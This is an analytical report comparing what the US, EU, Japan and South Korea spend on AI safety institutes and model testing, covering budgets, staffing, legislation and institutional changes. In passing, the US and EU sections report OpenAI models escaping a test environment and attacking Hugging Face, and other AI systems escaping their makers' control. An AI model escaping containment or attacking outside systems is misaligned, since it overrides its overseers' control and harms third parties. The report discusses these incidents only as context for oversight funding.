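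NIST's 2027 request gives the centre's existing budget as $11 million, although Congress had allowed up to $10 million. Two explanations fit the figures. NIST raised its whole AI budget by $0.947 million to cover inflation. If it assigned all of that to the centre, the existing budget would be $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million, and the requested increase of $16.053 million would bring the total to exactly $27 million. Alternatively, NIST may have given the centre the $1 million by which its AI budget exceeded $55 million, in which case the existing budget was $11 million before any rounding.

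The second explanation would also account for the $28.0 million that NIST officials used in June. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the centre's budget growing from $11.0 million to that figure. The $17.0 million increase appears to combine the requested $16.053 million with the adjustment for inflation. If the first explanation is correct, Gates and Szakal counted that adjustment twice. The discrepancy is only about $1 million either way, and $10 million is the better figure for 2026 because it is what Congress approved.

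Actual spending may have been lower in some years. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million, about three-quarters of it. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, presumably by using leftover money. If the centre followed the same pattern, it committed about $7.5 million in 2025 and $12.5 million in 2026.

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, so the centre's small budget does not reflect a shortage of money at the agency. The total included $663 million for projects that legislators had individually selected, 66 times as much as the centre received.

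### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration wanted to cut NIST's budget by more than half, to $854 million. Two-thirds of the cut came from dropping the legislators' projects, but NIST also proposed to reduce its research on quantum technology by about a third and to end federal support for a network that helps small manufacturers. NIST requested an increase beyond inflation only for its AI programme, and the whole increase was for the centre. This suggests that the administration attaches some importance to the centre.

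NIST planned to spend about $11 million of the new money on rapid tests of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million was for research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", an aim with no obvious counterpart in AISI's programme.

The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for the technical posts. AISI can pay up to £145,000, or roughly $193,000, so the American centre would have less to offer when recruiting from the same companies. Because new posts take time to fill, NIST expected the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5 million,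 less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, equipment, and communications and utilities.

With the increase, NIST's target is for the centre to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year by 2029. Without it, the target is four in 2027 and five a year by 2029.

Congress has not yet decided on the increase. Gates and Szakal report that the House appropriations draft would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the administration requested. They don't say how much of that would go to the centre. The committee could have divided the money differently from the request, so the draft may not include the increase.

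The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft on 12 November 2026, after a long delay, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). The draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which has no separate line for CAISSI. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies as a way to make the country more competitive.

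A temporary law has funded the government since fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. It expires on 11 December, and negotiations over the final amounts were still under way in late November, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws normally hold agencies close to the previous year's level, so $10 million a year remains the best estimate of the centre's budget for now. The $27 million is still a proposal.

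### A bill that authorises money without providing it

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

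The bill would authorise a total of $120 million over six years, but the centre would receive none of it without further votes, although FedScoop writes that the bill "provides" this money. The appropriations committees would still decide each year how much to grant, if anything. They can also fund a body that has no founding law, as they have done with the centre since fiscal 2024.

The $20 million is also less than the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" for everything the bill would require of the centre and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the full House.

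The amendment was withdrawn before the committee could vote on the $100 million, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that members opposed it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a figure above $20 million but did not want the question to endanger the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too. If the cap survives, it could matter as much as the money, because testing advanced models depends on a few people with rare skills.

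### Staff, directors and published evaluations

NIST had 93 posts for AI work of all kinds in fiscal 2026, only some of them at the centre. At the salaries and benefits that NIST budgeted for the new technical posts, $10 million would pay for about 45 to 50 specialists if the centre spent nothing on computing, contractors or travel. If it divided its money as the proposed expansion does, it would have about 16 full-time staff. These are rough estimates, but even the higher one is less than half of AISI's technical staff of more than 100.

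The centre has also struggled to keep a director. According to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News in November, the administration appointed a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since acted as director alongside his main job.

During the same period, the centre stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. No public explanation had emerged by November, so the cause could be the loss of leaders, a decision to keep results secret or something else.

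The halt matters when comparing national contributions because the centre may be spending as much as before while contributing less to the common good. Developers can still repair faults that the centre reports privately, but other governments and independent researchers cannot check its conclusions. The halt looks even odder given the 2027 request, in which NIST had offered Congress more published evaluations in return for more money.

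### The move towards the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on a report by the news site The Information, says they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time its director left after only days in the job.

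A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. CAISI has a role in the administration's system for testing frontier models before release. It makes some sense to place its leaders near the people who make decisions about AI, because test results are of limited use if they reach those people after a model is public.

By November the arrangement seemed to be partly in place. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Both accounts depend on anonymous officials, and an informal arrangement could change quickly.

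Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan experts should do this kind of work because the stakes for the public are high. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The president's interest could both help the centre win a larger budget and make it less willing to publish bad news. The concern about industry influence is at least reasonable. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump created the force, which coordinates federal AI policy, the week after meeting the leaders of the country's largest AI companies. But the centre stopped publishing before the October plan became public, so that plan alone cannot explain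 why it stopped.

The move could also make the centre's spending harder to track. Three salaries make little difference, but if more of the testing moves to the White House with the officials, some of its cost may appear in White House accounts. The programme could then grow while CAISI's budget stayed flat.

### AI testing elsewhere in the government

The centre's $10 million excludes about $46 million of other AI work at NIST, including standards, benchmarks and guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which many organisations use to manage the risks of their AI systems. Some of this work resembles what AISI does, while some is closer to ordinary measurement research. Without a finer breakdown, NIST's spending on AI safety in 2026 can only be estimated at between $10 million and $56 million, probably nearer the lower figure.

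Agencies concerned with national security do some of the most relevant testing. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce to coordinate research and tests on the dangers of AI models in areas such as nuclear weapons, biology and cyberattacks. Its first members included the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency, and the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories. The laboratories employ nuclear scientists with security clearances, whom a small civilian centre could not easily hire.

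There seems to be no published total for what these agencies spend on testing AI. The defence and energy budgets probably include this cost in much larger programmes for cyber security, weapons research and computing. The intelligence agencies disclose little beyond their overall budget, so outsiders could not find a figure for them even if one existed.

If only CAISI counts on the American side, other US agencies would need to spend about $70 million a year on similar work to match AISI's budget of about $80 million. If all of NIST's AI work counts, the gap is about $24 million. The Defense and Energy Departments could easily spend that much unnoticed, so the published figures don't establish that the US government as a whole spends less on testing AI than the British government does.

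But British defence and intelligence agencies presumably test AI systems too, and AISI's budget does not include their costs either, so the fairest comparison is between the two institutes.

### The case for a larger budget

Obernolte's argument is mainly about the centre's workload, which his bill would increase. In July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he told a House hearing that events had made the centre's work more urgent. He said the incident showed the need for the centre.

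Kratsios agreed at the same hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He emphasised recruiting people who can test advanced models. They earn far more at private companies, and he wanted the government to be able to attract them for limited tours of duty. His support is significant because he works for a president who generally favours leaving AI companies alone.

In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations had argued more broadly that reliable ways of measuring AI's abilities and risks would build public trust, protect people from harm and help keep the United States ahead. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

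The companies that want the government to pay for this would receive part of the benefit, because trusted tests could make customers more willing to buy their products. Taxpayers would bear the cost. This gives the companies a commercial reason to argue for public funding, but it does not make their argument wrong.

The supporters lack a detailed estimate of the cost. The April letter included no figure, and Obernolte admitted that his was uncertain. As a rough guide, at the cost per post in NIST's own plan, raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million would add about 190 posts. The centre would then have more staff than AISI has technical staff. That is a defensible ambition for the country with the largest AI industry, but NIST would need several years to hire so many people.

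### The case for a small centre

Most people who argue for a small centre either want someone else to do the work or want to decide the centre's duties before setting its budget. Neither Roll Call nor FedScoop reports anyone defending $10 million as the right amount.

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. This approach has some merit. Developers know their models better than any outsider, can test them throughout training and already pay for their own safety work. If they police themselves well, a government centre needs only enough staff to check a sample of the results.

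But even that limited role requires a centre that can check independently. The Trump administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises, and a company has reason to play down a fault that would delay a profitable product. Self-policing is therefore a better reason to avoid duplicate tests than to keep the centre at its present size.

Babin and Obernolte wanted to wait for a more practical reason. Neither defended the current budget, but both wanted to get the sum right before the bill went further. NIST's recent record gives some support for a gradual increase. In fiscal 2025 it had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff, and it left about a quarter of that year's AI appropriation uncommitted. A sudden tenfold increase could give the centre more money than it could spend well. The administration's request would avoid most of that problem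 because it adds 34 posts and allows time to fill them.

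## The European Union: a regulator that also tests models

The European Union spends about €9 million a year on work comparable to AISI's, counting only the safety unit of its AI Office, or about €24 million counting the whole office. Both figures are estimates, because the European Commission does not seem to publish an operating budget for the office. The AI Office is also a regulator, so much of its staff's work has no counterpart at the British and American institutes, which are not regulators.

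### What the office can compel

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office gained on that date. It can demand technical documents and information about how a company trained its model. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, including its source code if asked. Finally, the office can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

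The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

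The Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before it releases a model, which leaves an important gap in these powers. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the office could act, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. AISI, by contrast, often gets access to models before release but cannot require companies to give it.

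The office's mix of tasks makes its spending hard to classify. Users outside Europe benefit if the office gets a developer to repair a fault everywhere, but not if the developer only withdraws the model from the European market. When the staff check whether a company has a copyright policy, they are enforcing European law on a matter that AISI does not study.

The AI Office and AISI are still similar enough to compare. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that they have overlapping mandates and several shared functions. The overlap is greatest in the AI Office's safety unit, which examines risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

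### Staff and evaluation contracts

In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July. The difference could come from staff turnover or from who counts as staff, and it matters little for the cost.

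The office's total headcount is a poor measure of its safety work. The European Commission lists units for robotics and innovation alongside those for safety and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people combined, so about half of the office's staff work in other units.

The office is growing, but not all of the new staff will test models. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a set of proposed amendments to the AI Act, would make the office responsible for many finished AI products as well as the models they are built on. These include products made by the same company as the underlying model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The office would also run a "sandbox", in which companies can try out new systems under supervision. The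 Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, of which existing staff could fill 15, leaving 38 to recruit.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and Politis reports about 40 new posts in the safety and compliance units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, so a forecast should count them only once. It also should not attribute all of them to growth in the safety unit, because the Commission justified them by the need to supervise products.

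The office buys some of its testing from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports. Five of the six contracts each cover a type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

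Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors for these five are to hold workshops with the office to work out how a model might cause harm and at what point the danger becomes too great. They are also to build new evaluation tools, which the Commission will keep private. Secrecy stops developers from training their models to pass the tests, but it also means other governments can't simply reuse the tools, as they can with AISI's Inspect software.

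The contract on weapons was worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an American research organisation, won it. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* reports a three-year term and lists GovAI, a British research centre, among the partners. Some of the EU's money therefore supports the same small international group of specialists that the British and American institutes rely on.

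### A low and a high estimate

The only published sum resembling a budget for the AI Office is €46.5 million. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites this figure from the think tank Centre for Future Generations and compares it with the £100 million that Britain first gave AISI. Both were start-up sums, so neither shows what the institution costs in a year. Spread from 2024 to 2027, when the EU's long-term budget ends, €46.5 million would come to about €11.6 million a year. The €46.5 million might also exclude the salaries of permanent Commission officials.

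Staff numbers give a better estimate. The table is based on the assumptions that an average post costs €150,000 a year, including pensions and overheads, and that the €9.08 million of contracts is spread evenly over three years, as the FAR.AI contract is.

| What counts | Staff | Staff cost per year | Contracts per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unit only | 40 | €6.0 million | €3.0 million | €9.0 million |
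| Safety and compliance units | 71 | €10.7 million | €3.0 million | €13.7 million |
| Whole AI Office | 140 | €21.0 million | €3.0 million | €24.0 million |

If a post cost €100,000, the range would be €7 million to €17 million, and at €200,000 it would be €11 million to €31 million. The result depends more on which staff are counted than on the exact salary.

The estimates leave out computing, travel and any work by other EU bodies. Virkkunen told Parliament that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission's work, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. If ENISA tests that model, it will be doing work similar to AISI's, funded from its own budget.

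The low estimate is the better one to compare with AISI's budget, although it is probably a little too low, since lawyers in the compliance unit presumably help the safety unit obtain models and documents. At $1.15 to the euro, the estimates range from about $10 million to $28 million. The low figure is roughly what the American centre received in 2026, and even the high figure is about a third of AISI's planned budget.

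The €46.5 million may already include the contracts, so adding them to it could count the same money twice. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money for the contracts comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The Commission also planned to use that fund to finance the office itself.

### Who within the Union pays

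The EU budget funds the AI Office, including its officials' salaries and its contracts under Digital Europe. The budget's largest source of revenue is a payment from each member state based on its gross national income. Most of the rest comes from customs duties, a contribution based on value added tax and a charge on unrecycled plastic packaging. Several richer countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, receive a reduction in their income-based payments.

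Apart from those reductions, member states share the cost roughly in proportion to national income. Germany has about a quarter of the Union's income, so it would pay around €6 million of the high estimate of €24 million. Malta, with about 0.1%, would pay around €24,000.

This arrangement leaves little room for free-riding inside the Union. Malta cannot cut its payment on the grounds that Germany has already paid for enough testing, just as NATO's smaller members could not cut their fixed percentages for shared pipelines. A government that wants to pay less has to persuade the others to accept a smaller office. The exploitation hypothesis could still apply to the EU as a whole, because it has no obligation to match British or American spending.

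The member states may not have paid anything extra for the AI Office. Kroet (2024), in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reports that governments questioned the Commission's plan to hire about 100 people with money reshuffled within the Digital Europe programme. This kind of transfer leaves national contributions unchanged but means less money for other digital projects. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026) records another reshuffle in October 2025, which reduced several projects and cancelled two strands of work to make room for new priorities.

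A small part of the money comes from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the Union but contribute to Digital Europe and take part on the same terms as member states. Norway therefore helps pay for AI testing although it has no seat of its own in the institutes' network.

### National institutes and double counting

France is the only member state with its own seat in the network. In January 2025 its government set up INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, by linking four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of data specialists. INESIA is not a separate legal body, so much of its cost is probably spread across its members' budgets. Adding those budgets together would greatly exaggerate French spending on AI safety, because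 they also pay for a lot of unrelated work. An accurate figure would cover only the staff and projects that the four organisations assign to INESIA.

Germany has relevant expertise but no institute in the network. Its Federal Office for Information Security studies the security of AI systems. The German Aerospace Center has an Institute for AI Safety and Security, but it mainly develops dependable AI for uses such as aviation and transport rather than independently testing frontier models for a government.

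A comparison that includes both France and the EU can easily count France twice. If the EU appears as a single payer, its total should include INESIA's costs, and French GDP should appear only as part of the EU's. If France appears separately, its total should include its share of the AI Office's cost, and the figures for the rest of the EU should exclude that share and French GDP. Contracts can also be counted twice. If LNE tested a model for the AI Office, the payment would appear in the EU's accounts and in LNE's spending, so it should count only for the EU, which provided the money.

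Member states also need authorities to enforce the AI Act on systems outside the AI Office's remit. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. The comparison excludes these authorities because they are market regulators. Including them would also create a false trend, because the Commission expects its new responsibilities to reduce costs for national governments. Some of the AI Office's growth therefore replaces work that member states would otherwise have had to fund.

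### Whether the office is too small

Critics of the AI Office mostly argue that it has too few people to supervise the world's largest technology companies. Christoph calls it "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

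In an op-ed in European Business Review, a member of the European Parliament asked for more than 200 staff in the safety and compliance units. The benchmark was the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Virkkunen had promised to expand that team to 200. The comparison is reasonable even though that law differs from the AI Act, since both require the Commission to investigate some of the same companies.

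Recruitment problems have contributed to the shortage, which money alone does not explain. At €150,000 each, 160 people would cost €24 million a year, a little over 2% of Digital Europe's budget for 2026. Transformer reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of just over 140 came months after that deadline. When Transformer reported, the safety unit had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI, but it had no permanent head, and the office had not yet found a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

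Virkkunen answered doubts about the office's technical capacity by saying that most of the safety unit's staff are technical specialists, that ENISA supports them, and that companies would have to cooperate from August 2026. The Commission can also call on its contractors and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This is a fair reply to the claim that the office can't test models at all. A regulator with legal powers can make developers hand over results that AISI might have to produce itself, so it may need fewer testers. But the office's staff still have to judge whether a company's evidence is sound, and defend that judgement if the company goes to court.

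The new posts will give the safety unit little more time for testing frontier models unless the office's additional duties turn out to be lighter than expected. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission acknowledged that the office's staff were already "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act, and it requested 38 more people to handle those additional duties.

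## Japan and South Korea: small institutes beside large industrial programmes

Japan and South Korea run their AI safety institutes inside larger public bodies, so their costs are at least as hard to isolate as those of the EU's safety unit. Japan provided ¥8.8 billion (about $55 million) for its institute in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, more than twenty times the ¥380 million of a year earlier. South Korea does not seem to publish a budget for its institute, which probably costs around ₩6 billion ($4 million) a year.

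Both governments spend far more on developing AI domestically than on their safety institutes. Japan granted ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026 to one project to develop a national model, and Korea planned to spend ₩2.3 trillion on AI research and development in 2026.

### Japan's institute and its budget

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, a few months after Britain. The secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies, including IPA, take part in the institute's work, according to the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings.

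The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). Some of them also hold posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent is probably lower.

The plan describes the institute's budget and staff as far smaller than those in Britain and the United States. The budget was far smaller, but the plan also puts the American centre at about 30 people in 2024, so Japan was not behind the United States on headcount. The plan acknowledges that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or test models, and had mainly produced guides for companies. It relied on others for technical work. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for checking the safety of Japanese-language models, and the electronics company NEC built an automated testing tool under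 contract. The safety institute released both under its own name.

Some of the cost of the institute's work therefore appears in its partners' accounts. The sums below are those whose descriptions mention the institute or its field. Japan's fiscal years begin in April and are named after the year in which they begin.

| Budget | Amount | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, supplementary | ¥380 million | The institute |
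| Fiscal 2025, ordinary | ¥600 million | All measures for safe and secure AI, with the institute at the centre |
| Fiscal 2025, supplementary | ¥8.8 billion | Strengthening the institute, including research by a partner body |
| Fiscal 2026, ordinary | ¥1.1 billion | All AI governance |

The last row comes from *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of government AI spending, which has no separate line for the institute. About ¥900 million of the ¥1.1 billion is for research on trustworthy generative AI and for surveys under Japan's AI law, which leaves at most about ¥200 million for anything else. The summary also omits programmes whose AI component officials could not separate out. IPA's general operating grant is probably one of them, and may cover some of the institute's routine costs. At an assumed ¥15 million per post, 31 people would cost about ¥470 million a year.

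The Cabinet Office transferred the institute's ¥8.8 billion to METI on 30 January 2026, for METI to pass on to IPA, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. IPA then hires companies to do much of the work. METI's schedule for one of the projects runs from January 2026 to March 2027 and begins with time for contracts, so IPA will probably spend most of the money in fiscal 2026. ¥8.8 billion is therefore the best available figure for that year.

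Japan's ¥8.8 billion is about two-thirds of AISI's planned budget for 2026–27 and more than five times what Congress allowed the American centre. But it is a one-off sum and would raise Japan's burden ratio for only one year. It also includes research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, which the government commissioned from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AISI does little comparable work, so a strict comparison would count only part of the ¥8.8 billion, though the government has not said how much.

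### Plans to match Britain

In December 2025 a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to use Britain's AISI as its benchmark and double the Japanese institute's staff to 60 as soon as possible. On the same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, on a par with Britain. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, more testing by Britain gives Japan a reason to do less, but Japanese politicians treated Britain's work as a reason to expand their own institute.

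The Cabinet Office's roadmap is slower than Takaichi's instruction suggests. It sets targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but no date for reaching 200. To reach 60, the government asked ministries to lend the institute 13 people for a year or two, starting between April and July 2026. Five would write safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, three would work on security, and the rest would handle administration, foreign relations and surveys of how people use AI. METI and IPA were also changing the pay rules so that the institute could offer specialists more than a civil servant's salary.

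At the assumed ¥15 million each, even 60 staff would account for only about a tenth of the ¥8.8 billion. Most of the rest will go to contractors, computing and partner bodies. Japan has in effect funded a large research programme before the institute has the staff to run it, and the quality of the results will depend on whether a few dozen people can supervise so much outside work.

The cabinet approved a revised AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, only seven months after the first. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) connects the revision to the launch of Anthropic's Mythos model and the growing threat of cyberattacks. In the draft, Japan's Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the institute has four main tasks:

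- writing guidelines for the safe development and use of AI, including AI agents
- testing highly capable models, to help prevent threats to national security
- collecting and sharing information on vulnerabilities and incidents from around the world
- helping to set international standards

The draft promises a "drastic" strengthening of the institute and more technical staff, but gives neither a headcount nor a sum.

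The budget for fiscal 2027, which the cabinet would normally settle in late December 2026, will matter more than the plan. The supplementary money is due to run out around March 2027, and the ordinary budget has so far provided very little. In spring 2026 the Cabinet Office was still studying ways to give the institute stable funding, including changing the law to make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for it. If the institute again depends on a supplementary budget, it will struggle to offer permanent jobs to the specialists it needs.

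### South Korea's institute inside ETRI

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. ETRI lists the safety institute as one of its units, alongside research laboratories and the administration division, so the safety institute's salaries, offices and equipment are part of ETRI's spending. Dividing ETRI's budget by its number of units would not give a meaningful estimate of the safety institute's cost, because the units differ greatly in size.

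No current headcount seems to be public either. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director* reported at the opening that the institute had too few people for its international work. A staff of 20 to 40, roughly the size of Japan's institute before its expansion, would cost ₩3 billion to ₩10 billion a year if each person cost ₩150 million to ₩250 million, including overheads and routine research expenses. Thirty people at ₩200 million each would cost ₩6 billion. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and it leaves out any large computing or research contracts that ETRI pays for separately.

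South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute a permanent legal basis, which the American centre still lacks. The institute's duties include analysing AI risks, researching safety policy, developing evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with institutes abroad. The Act allows the government to fund this work but does not fix an amount, so the institute's funding is no more assured than the American centre's.

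The Korean AI Safety Institute's research covers some of the same dangers as AISI's. In January 2026 it hosted a four-day exchange, convened by the US State Department, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The institute presented tests of AI agents in closed environments and a method for automatically generating dangerous questions about such weapons. It was also developing a software platform for large-scale testing. Participants visited ETRI and the state's defence research agency. This research is more specialised than the guides for companies that made up most of the Japanese institute's early work, and it shows that a small budget does not rule out useful research on severe risks.

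MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) puts Korea's wider AI budget for 2026 at ₩9.9 trillion ($6.7 billion), nearly three times the previous year's. The science ministry planned to start building a National AI Computing Center, help secure 260,000 advanced chips and complete the first version of a national model. For 2027 the government has proposed ₩4.1 trillion for AI research and development, up 69.1%, according to Money Today (2026). None of these figures shows how much the safety institute will get. If its ₩6 billion budget grew at the same rate as AI research, it would reach about ₩10 billion in 2027, but nothing in the proposal guarantees that.

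### Safety budgets against industrial subsidies

On 30 June 2026, METI announced the ¥387.3 billion grant to develop a "physical AI" model, which can control robots and will be widely available to Japanese companies. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) reports that Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and others, leads the project with engineers from SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks. AIST will support the work. Noetra plans to release a first model within the fiscal year and an improved one every year after that. Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026) reports that the grant covers only the first year of a five-year project, to which the government has committed up to ¥1 trillion.

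The grant is 77% of the ¥502.7 billion that the Japanese government budgeted for AI in fiscal 2026, and 44 times the ¥8.8 billion for the safety institute.

Korea has no single grant that is equally suitable for comparison. The ₩9.9 trillion budget includes the national model and the computing centre, but it covers AI projects of every kind, so using it would exaggerate the imbalance. A cautious substitute is the ₩2.3 trillion for AI research and development reported in MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025), which probably includes work on the national model but may leave out much of the spending on chips and buildings.

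| Country | Safety institute | Domestic AI development | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, fiscal 2026 | ¥8.8 billion (one-off) | ¥387.3 billion (one project) | 44 to 1 |
| South Korea, 2026 | About ₩6 billion (estimate) | ₩2.3 trillion (all AI research and development) | About 380 to 1 |

The difference between the two countries is less certain than it appears in the table. The Korean ratio could be anywhere from 230 to 770, depending on what the institute costs, and it covers a whole research budget, while the Japanese ratio covers a single project. Japan's position is also very recent. In the ordinary budget for fiscal 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office listed ¥600 million for safe and secure AI and ¥178 billion for AI innovation, a ratio close to Korea's.

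Neither ratio proves that a government neglects safety. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, whereas a few dozen good researchers can find serious faults in one. An efficient government would therefore spend much more on development than on testing. The announced industrial sums may also shrink before anyone spends them. Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* cites critics of Korea's plans who complained of a lack of detail and poor coordination between ministries.

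A lack of government money for AI does not explain the small safety budgets. Japan could have paid for another year of its institute at the expanded level by cutting the Noetra grant by 2.3%. Korea could double its institute's budget with about 0.3% of its AI research funds.

### What officials want from the institutes

Japanese officials openly treat safety as part of industrial policy. Under the Cabinet Office's plan, the institute is meant to supply what the country needs for "trustworthy AI" and to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Two of its three missions are to spread reliable AI products and to make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards. Only the third, preventing harm to citizens and threats to national security, resembles AISI's main purpose.

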